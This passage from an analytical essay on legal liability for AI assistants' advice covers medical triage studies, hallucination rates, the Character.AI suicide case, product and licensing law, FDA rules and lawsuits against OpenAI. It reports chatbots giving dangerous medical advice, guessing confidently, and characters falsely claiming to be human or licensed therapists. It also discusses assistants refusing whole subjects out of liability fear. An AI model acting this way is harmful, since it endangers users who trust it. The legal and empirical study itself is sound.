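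Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical benchmark. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

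This makes it harder to infer the safety of advice from a test of the model. But it does not straightforwardly support tiering by reliance, because many participants failed by ignoring a correct suggestion, and more trust would have helped them. A regulator would miss these failures by counting only how many people accept an assistant's wrong answers, so a trial should also count the right answers that people reject.

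The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

### What newer models change

Developers have since replaced all three models in the experiment. A current assistant may be better at asking about symptoms a user forgets to mention, and the gap may well have narrowed. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Most later research does not settle this because it tests newer models without human users.

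Those tests do show that the models themselves still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers and was the most consistent, but all three models treated some urgent cases as less urgent than they were. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models sometimes miss necessary care, recommend unnecessary care, and change their advice when a patient's wording varies in medically irrelevant ways. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health that found errors in both directions.

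*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap between models and their users. A written test case already contains the important symptoms in clear language, whereas a real patient has to work out what to mention. Doctors address this by taking a history. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. If so much depends on the questions, a model that asked them well could close much of the gap. That would be an improvement in capability, but developers could measure it properly only with real people.

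The user's knowledge matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students presumably knew which details were important and could judge the model's suggestions. The same assistant might therefore be very useful to a medical student but of little use to her patients.

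*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) says that the best models now rival or exceed physicians on demanding diagnostic tasks, but that the gap in the Oxford experiment "is not a peculiarity of a single study". Only repeating the experiment with today's assistants and ordinary users would show how much of the gap remains.

### Knowing more and guessing more

An adviser who admits ignorance is less dangerous than one who guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of how often models do each, using factual questions from many fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%.

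The testing firm Artificial Analysis published the following rates in autumn 2026.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Month of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November |
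| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November |

A more capable model is not necessarily more likely to decline questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models in both overall ability and factual knowledge, but reports that it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not get right.

Google's two models show how this can affect users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon. But Carbon guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, which comes to about 4.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon guessed on 4% of the remaining 52%, or about 2.1 per 100, so Carbon gave more than twice as many wrong answers even though it also gave more correct ones.

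Models can become more knowledgeable and also guess less, though. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its hallucination rate was 41 points lower. Developers seem to have considerable control over how much their models guess, so a regulator could reasonably set a standard for guessing.

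These rates come from questions about facts that a model has to recall, so they are not error rates for advice. An assistant that can search for the answer would probably make fewer mistakes. The rates still matter for reliance, because a user often cannot tell a confident guess from knowledge.

### Error, trust and the total harm

How much harm an assistant's mistakes do depends on how often it is wrong, how often people act on its answers, and how often somebody notices a mistake in time. If users are equally likely to act on right and wrong answers, then:

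harmful acts per 1,000 answers = 1,000 × error rate × share acted on × share of errors not caught

The last share covers only the errors that users are about to act on. This table uses invented numbers to compare an older model with a newer one that is more accurate and more trusted.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 3% |
| Share of answers acted on | 20% | 70% |
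| Share of errors not caught | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful acts per 1,000 answers | 10 | about 19 |
| Correct answers acted on per 1,000 | 180 | 679 |

The older model gives 100 wrong answers. Users set out to act on 20 of them, and half of those mistakes are caught in time, which leaves 10 harmful acts. The newer model gives only 30 wrong answers, but users set out to act on 21 of them and rarely notice the mistake, which leaves about 19 harmful acts.

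Each decision to follow the newer model is safer than a decision to follow the older one, but the newer model's total harm is greater because people follow it much more often. Its users act on 679 correct answers, against 180 for the older model. There is one harmful act for every 36 correct answers acted on with the newer model, and one for every 18 with the older one. The older model's lower total harm therefore does not show that it is better.

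Which model is better overall depends on the subject. With the newer model, users act on 499 more correct answers and take about 9 more harmful actions, so it is better unless a harmful action is more than about 56 times as bad as a correct answer is good. It is almost certainly better for questions about returning a pair of shoes. It may not be better for questions about whether to go to hospital, because a missed stroke is so serious and many of the correct answers will only confirm what the user already planned to do.

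The formula also shows two ways to bring the newer model's harm back down to 10. Its developer could cut the error rate from 3% to about 1.6%. Or the deployer could make mistakes easier to notice, for example by linking to sources or having a pharmacist review certain answers, until users missed 48% instead of 90% of the errors they were about to act on. A capability tier encourages only the first, although the second may be cheaper.

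The calculation assumes that people act equally often on right and wrong answers. This is a simplification, but the Oxford participants came close to doing so. If users get better at spotting mistakes, the calculation will overstate the harm.

### Capability as evidence about reliance

Because relying on a model becomes more reasonable as the model improves, a court or regulator applying the reliance line will still need evidence about capability. Similarly, Freshfields report the Taskforce's view that liability for what an autonomous AI system does will depend largely on the system's capabilities and limitations, its degree of autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have done.

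Accuracy on the relevant task would be better evidence of whether reliance is reasonable than training compute, which reveals little about how well a model answers a particular kind of question. How often the model guesses and how well ordinary people do when they use it would also be better evidence. A low guessing rate especially helps a user show that reliance was reasonable, because users have better reason to believe an assistant's answers if it usually admits when it does not know.

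What users could have known also matters. Few people read benchmark results, so most users know about a model's accuracy only from advertising and their own experience. If a company withheld poor test results, those results would be evidence that the company was careless, not that the user was.

Suppose that, instead of ChatGPT 3.5, the Swiss patient with double vision had used a later assistant that performed as well as emergency doctors in trials with real patients, and that its maker had advertised this result. His decision to stay at home would look much more reasonable, even if the assistant had given him the same answer.

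## The case for lines that do without reliance

A faulty product can injure people who never relied on it. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, who sued Lyft, claiming that the design of its app had distracted the driver. A Florida judge held that the app was a product, so product liability law applied to defects in it. The injured person had not relied on the app, and the claim did not require it.

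Some critics of the reliance line would judge AI assistants by whether their design is safe. Others would look at whether an assistant does work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Free-speech advocates would treat most of an assistant's answers like passages in a book, so a wrong answer would rarely lead to liability, even if trusting it was reasonable.

### The Character.AI case

The leading ruling on chatbots as products is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, started using it in April 2023, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and believed that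 the character he loved was real. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims continue. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a claim.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products, but that some, as in *Brookes*, have applied product law to the software that delivers them. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms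 such as stuttering.

The defendants also argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that they had nothing like a hospital's custody of a patient. But in Florida a duty also arises when someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk to people in general that they can control. Garcia's allegations met that test, so she did not have to show that her son was entitled to trust the characters.

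Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had compared the chatbots with video-game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

The case never reached trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Conway's order does not bind other judges. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reports that Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Google and Character.AI, on terms that were not available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion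 Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer.

Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas in it is hard to apply to a chatbot. An age check is separate from anything the chatbot writes, but when a character insists that it is human, that is both a design choice and part of what the chatbot writes. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Another court reasoned the opposite way when a bereaved family blamed Netflix's recommendation algorithm in a case about a drama that depicted a teenager's suicide. The court wrote, "Without the content, there would be no claim" (quoted in Tone, 2026, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*).

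### Judging the design instead of the answer

*Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School article prompted by an insurer's claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's legal help, offers a way to apply product law to bad advice. It separates liability for what a system wrote from liability for leaving out controls that would have prevented a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts judging the output would have to examine every conversation separately, while a ruling on the design would apply to every user, and the company could not avoid it with a disclaimer.

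Design faults can be ordinary. Margot Kaminski, in the online legal scholarship review journal Jotwell, summarises Nina Brown's list of faults that could make a chatbot produce defamatory statements. They include training it on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, and failing to test it.

This approach would help the Swiss patient with double vision. He could argue that ChatGPT should have asked about other signs of a stroke before it reassured him. He would not have to show that he was right to believe the answer. He also would not have to show that a legal person had made a statement to him, which was the weak point in a claim for negligent misstatement.

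The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive. But a substantial update can count as a new product, so an assistant already available may soon come under the new rules.

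It is less clear whether the directive covers a wrong answer. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the 1985 directive. AI developers will presumably argue that their assistants' answers are information too. A claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, whereas the newspaper's printing press had no such defect.

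English law is narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods and electricity. Software built into a car probably counts as part of the car, but it is doubtful whether the Act covers an assistant used through a website. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, announced a review of product liability in 2025. For now, someone in England injured by a chatbot's answer would normally have to prove negligence. Canadian claimants have to prove negligence for any product, as Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* explains.

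Neither the directive nor the 1987 Act covers purely financial loss, so a product-defect line built on them would miss much of the harm that legal and financial assistants can do.

### How reliance comes back

Product law still depends on what people can reasonably expect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", and the 1987 Act uses a similar phrase. Many American courts treat a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court confirmed this consumer-expectation test in 2015, so a jury in *Garcia* would probably have had to apply it.

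Being entitled to expect an assistant to be safe is close to being entitled to rely on what it tells you. A court would look at much the same evidence for both, including the advertising, the warnings and the uses the company could foresee. The main difference is that the test in product law is what people in general are entitled to expect, so a claimant does not lose merely for being gullible. But if everybody came to believe that chatbots often invent things, a company could argue that nobody was entitled to expect better.

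Some American courts avoid this problem by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. A court could compare an assistant with a version that also asks a few questions about stroke symptoms. It would not need to know what consumers expected, but to judge how much harm the questions would prevent, it would still need to know how many people act on the unsafe answers. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* suggests that product claims may come to depend on whether a system supplied unsafe guidance for "foreseeable reliance".

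A claim for failure to warn depends even more on users' behaviour. In Florida, claimants lose if they did not read the warnings they were given or already knew about the danger, because a better warning would have made no difference. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway held that this allegation was enough at that stage. The Petrie-Flom Center reports that the share of AI responses with medical disclaimers fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Injured users could allege that they should have been warned, but they would still have to show that a disclaimer would have changed what they did.

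Garcia's claim for deceptive trade practices also depended partly on what her son believed. Some of the app's characters claimed to be licensed therapists, and he had talked to one. Conway let the claim continue because the complaint alleged that Garcia's son thought the characters were real people, although it did not specifically allege that he thought the therapist was licensed.

A product-defect line can protect people who relied on the product unreasonably and bystanders who did not rely on anything. To apply it to bad advice, though, a regulator would still need much of the evidence about users that makes the reliance line hard to apply.

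### Work reserved for licensed people

A licensed-activity line needs less of that evidence. Someone who practises medicine without a licence breaks the law even if the advice was correct and the patient didn't believe it.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would apply this idea to chatbots that impersonate professionals in many fields, including medicine, pharmacy, nursing and engineering. Its main provision on law, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, bars a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it.

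Under the New York bill, users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a proprietor could not avoid liability by disclosing that the chatbot is not human. The bill applies to companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not to outside developers that only license the technology to them. A pharmacy chain would therefore be responsible for its own assistant, even if it ran on an OpenAI model, while OpenAI would be responsible only for its own products, such as ChatGPT.

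The bill has not become law. It reached its third reading in the Senate on 4 March 2026, according to the law firm Dechert. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, as LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records, and it was still there in September. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it first. Several other states have passed narrower laws, including limits on AI therapy.

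Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a person who impersonates a doctor and makes somebody ill would be criminally liable, and that chatbots should meet the same standard. A deeper justification for licensing is that patients and clients often cannot judge advice until it is too late, which is just as true when the advice comes from software. Legislators have also already listed the professions they consider risky enough to license, so a company could consult the list before releasing a product.

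The list would help less than it seems to, because each profession's boundaries are vague. New York law defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosing any physical condition. Yet nobody would normally prosecute a neighbour for saying that double vision usually passes, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT would break the rule by writing the same thing. Bloomberg Government objects that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends.

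Licensing rules also vary from place to place. In England, almost anyone can give general legal advice, because the law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised lawyers. The same assistant could therefore be in a high tier in New York and a low one in London, although its users run similar risks. Some dangerous advice, such as telling a forager which mushrooms are safe to eat, needs no licence in either place.

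### Who benefits from licensing

Another objection is that licensing protects the people who already hold licences. Professions have a financial interest in defining their work broadly, since every question an assistant has to refuse could become a paid appointment. People who cannot afford the appointment lose the most. A company that risks a lawsuit over any substantive answer may have its assistant refuse whole subjects. The Petrie-Flom Center warns that refusing to answer questions about drug interactions drives people to less reliable sources.

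Supporters of the New York bill can reply that a user who receives good advice has no losses to sue for, so the bill makes companies pay only when the advice does harm. They can also point out that bad advice most harms people who cannot afford a second opinion. Cheap assistants may improve access, but this does not show that companies should not be responsible for their assistants' mistakes.

This reply is convincing only if companies have a lawful way to offer the service. If only a human can hold a licence, the rule is in effect a ban that companies break at their own risk. Lawmakers could instead create a licence for software. Stanford Law School's article proposes that outside reviewers vet legal assistants before release, and that developers get some protection from liability if they build in refusals, keep records and disclose what the system does not know about local rules. But the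 required refusals would cover any tailored legal conclusion, which is often what someone without a lawyer needs.

### Treating an answer like a page in a book

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms they could eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

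The readers lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy. The judges feared that strict liability would deter people from sharing ideas. They also refused to require a warning, because the publisher could not know what to warn about without checking the text. Yet the readers' reliance looks reasonable on most of the considerations in the cases about advice. They had bought a reference book for this purpose and could not easily verify its contents.

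The court distinguished earlier cases that treated aeronautical charts as products by describing a chart as a highly technical tool, like a compass, and the encyclopedia as more like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be like a compass.

In 2023, Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, examined how courts might extend such cases to AI. According to Jotwell's summary, she argues that a developer should not be liable if its system's output is like a book, but might owe a higher duty if the output is like a professional's advice in a specialised field. Courts could also compare the system with a precocious child who wanders off, and ask whether the developer supervised it properly. They would then focus on what the developer does to find and reduce recurring harms.

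Bambauer concludes in *Negligent AI Speech* that existing duties could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on which comparison a court chooses. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications reports that she suggests starting with a presumption that developers owe the same duties for a chatbot's answers as Google owes for its search results or publishers owe for mass media.

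Tone, who works for the free-speech organisation FIRE, makes the case more forcefully. A newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, but an AI developer cannot review every answer. Developers who faced broad liability would therefore use blunt tools and might block whole subjects. He also thinks people can generally weigh what they read and disregard it. He compares answers that do not resemble publications to advice from a stranger, for which courts have often refused to impose a duty.

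Free-speech protection would not necessarily rule out liability. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, thinks that many AI outputs are protected speech but that courts can still punish speech such as defamation. Salib (2024) doubts that AI outputs are protected, arguing that protected speech must be a communication from a protected speaker. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, criticises Conway for refusing to treat chatbot output as speech, because she considers words written to answer a question plainly expressive. But she accepts Conway's product ruling because it was limited to features of the app. Free-speech advocates can therefore support some product claims, such as one over a missing age check.

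### The mushroom in the user's hand

The comparison with a book works best for general information. Suppose a forager asks an assistant how to recognise a death cap, one of the deadliest mushrooms, and the answer leaves out an important feature. An encyclopedia could have made the same mistake.

She then photographs a mushroom from her basket and asks whether she can have it for dinner, and the assistant says yes. The publisher in *Winter* could not know what was in a particular reader's basket, but she has shown the assistant the mushroom and told it that she wants to eat it. The assistant's developer can also warn her more simply than the publisher could, by making the assistant warn everyone who asks about eating wild mushrooms, without first working out which answers are wrong.

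The developer's role also differs from the publisher's. Putnam only distributed a book that others had written, while the developer built the system that wrote the answer. The court did not decide whether the book's authors were liable. If the developer received a publisher's protection, the forager would have no human author to sue instead.

If she had used an app sold for identifying mushrooms, she could argue that the app was like a faulty compass. This is harder to argue about a general-purpose assistant, which nobody designed for one particular result. In one of the chart cases, *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the court also stressed that the company had mass-produced its charts, and contrasted them with data supplied as part of an individually tailored service. A personal answer is therefore a poor match for the book or the chart and looks more like a consultation, where courts already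 use reliance to decide who is responsible.

The comparison with a stranger also has problems. Tone relies on *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The court held that an adult with all his mental faculties could decide for himself whether to jump. But that case concerned a taunt, whereas the forager received false information, which section 311 of the *Restatement* covers separately. The court's reasoning about adults also would not fit a 14-year-old such as Sewell.

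Liability could still silence useful answers, and the risk is greatest for general questions. Lidsky and Daves's *Inevitable Errors* proposes a compromise for defamation, in which the law would treat developers as distributors of information if they warned users about hallucinations and kept records for a limited time. The forager needs more than a general warning. Tone accepts that the comparisons are harder to sustain when a system coaches a user through a harmful act or takes actions of its own. His argument gives good reason to keep duties light for general information, but much less reason to excuse a verdict on the mushroom the forager is about to eat.

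### Where these views part from the reliance view

One disagreement is about harm that does not result from a decision by the user. A product-defect line can cover the person whom the Lyft driver hit, but a reliance line cannot. When the user does decide, free-speech advocates treat that choice as a reason to excuse the speaker, while on the reliance view it matters whether the choice was a sensible response to what the speaker said. Sewell's case fits neither description well, because his mother's main complaint was that the app had drawn him into a damaging attachment, not that he had followed bad advice.

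The views also differ on how much personalisation matters. The free-speech argument is strongest when thousands of people could have read the same words. On the reliance view, an answer becomes more serious as it becomes more specific to one person's facts and plans. Personalisation matters less under the product line, because a dangerous design can affect every user. Under the licensed-activity line, it matters only where it turns information into professional practice.

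The remaining disagreement is about who can prevent the error most cheaply. Suppose 100,000 people a year use a mushroom app, and each could avoid a mistake by paying an expert £5 to look at the mushroom, for a total of £500,000. If the developer could prevent the same mistakes for £50,000, it makes sense to put the duty on the developer. But if users could confirm each answer in a few seconds, it might make more sense to leave the checking to them.

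Supporters of product liability usually expect the manufacturer to be able to prevent harm more cheaply than the user, while free-speech advocates put more trust in the reader. Supporters of licensing would rather have a trained professional involved. The reliance view does not decide in advance who should guard against bad advice. The bank in *Steel* could easily have checked what it was told, unlike Mrs Smith, so a regulator using this line would have to find out how hard each kind of advice is to check.

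## Medical assistants

American law already uses reliance to sort medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some programs that advise doctors from medical device rules, which can require a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is safe and effective before selling it. One condition is that the maker does not intend doctors to "rely primarily" on the program's recommendations.

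### Software that a doctor can check

A program has to meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives or supports recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they can use their own judgement.

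The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern, so a program that analyses them is still a device. To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. The program should also alert the doctor when patient information is missing.

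The doctor needs time as well as an explanation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA oversight, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA thinks a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to depend too heavily on automated suggestions. This bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the program did not mention it.

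The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not. In particular, a program that gave only one recommendation failed the test. Since January 2026 the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The change seems sensible, because adding implausible treatments to a list would not help a doctor check the appropriate one. National Law Review calls the change a little ironic, since the FDA had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier when it rejected a petition against them.

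Congress also allowed the US health secretary, after a period for public comment, to withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The exemption's main weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends, not on how often doctors check the recommendations. A tired doctor may accept the first suggestion without opening the guideline behind it. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, which could reveal this. Language models can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation. The doctor then has to consult the guideline itself, so the program saves less time than it seems to.

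### Why the exemption does not cover software for patients

The statute mentions only health care professionals, so the FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers as a device, however well it explains those recommendations. This distinction makes sense because a doctor who learns that a recommendation was tested only on people under 60 knows to take that into account when the patient is 80, while the patient may not realise that it matters. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) similarly reports that tools for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able to spot errors.

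Many patients use software that no medical regulator has examined. A product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it intends no medical purpose, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are spreading while no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Software for specialists has to explain the basis for its recommendations to stay exempt, while a chatbot that advises patients does not, which is nearly the reverse of what a line based on reasonable reliance should produce.

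The FDA is reconsidering its approach. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and does not change any rules. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper assesses risk on two scales, one for how independently the software directs or takes action and one for how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) describes four levels on the first scale, from information that directs nobody to full autonomy.

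The second scale is close to a reliance test, but the first could rate safer advice as riskier. The paper's example of more directive software is a program that tells a patient to seek emergency care rather than giving a risk score. For someone with signs of a stroke, the direct instruction is much safer. A regulator that used the first scale would need to separate instructions to get help from instructions to stay at home, because wrongly telling a patient to stay at home does far more harm.

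The paper also has to deal with the division between model developers and device companies. Applied Clinical Trials describes a proposed file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could give the FDA information about it. The file would not authorise any medical use, and a company selling a device built on the model would still have to prove that the device was safe and effective. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that doctors' organisations and other provider groups want technology companies, not clinicians, to be responsible, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. This argument is persuasive for hidden flaws in a model, but less so for a mistake that a doctor could have found by reading the patient's notes.

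### Whether patients trust the answers, and whether warnings help

Experiments suggest that patients have trouble telling which answers to trust. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform, and the rest came from a language model and had been checked for accuracy by physicians. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the inaccurate ones.

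In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical advice to 2,280 people and varied only the label naming its source. Participants who believed that the advice came from AI, or from a doctor using AI, thought it less reliable and were less willing to follow it than those who believed a doctor had written it alone. The two findings are compatible, because a label can lower trust in every answer without showing which answer is wrong. Both studies asked people about imaginary situations, so they measured what people said they would do.

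In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that medical disclaimers had nearly disappeared since 2022. They gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the outputs for phrases saying that the system was not a substitute for a professional. The share of image interpretations with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025, almost as large a drop as for written answers. The study did not test whether the disclaimers protected users.

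A warning about a particular answer can change what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of the wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's unclear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This supports judging a warning by its effect in a trial, because a lawyer reading the two wordings might have missed the difference.

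People's reasons for asking a chatbot also affect whether they check its answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of US adults from early 2026. Among those who used AI for health advice, 65% said wanting information quickly was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Someone who uses a chatbot to avoid an embarrassing conversation with a doctor will probably not ask a doctor to confirm the answer.

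When a user acts on bad advice, it can be hard for others to find out. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and asked ChatGPT about it. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after several days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, and companies to report harmful ones much as drug makers report side effects. A regulator who tiers products by reliance would need such reports to learn whether people rely on a product more heavily than its maker predicted.

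### Three lawsuits against OpenAI

Three suits filed in California in 2026 show how claimants present reliance on medical answers. What follows are their allegations.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July. According to Quartz (2026), he says he spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* (Bonk, 2026) reports claims for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine.

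Winters's lawyers emphasise trust. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* says that ChatGPT used his faith against him while "coaching him away from the hospital". Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that spiritual guidance often accompanied the medical advice. If a court accepts this account, several of the usual considerations help him. The advice was personal, its purpose was obvious, and it set a threshold for seeing a doctor that he could not assess. However, he could presumably have called a doctor at any time during those months, which counts against him. OpenAI also denies professing medical skill. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) reports that the company's spokesman said that "ChatGPT is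 not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued OpenAI in May. Nelson had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked ChatGPT whether the sedative Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT called the combination dangerous, but then suggested a dose and offered more help. He died within hours. Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death* attributes his death to a combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol. His mother told reporters that he "trusted ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version no longer available, and that it has continued to strengthen how ChatGPT responds in acute situations.

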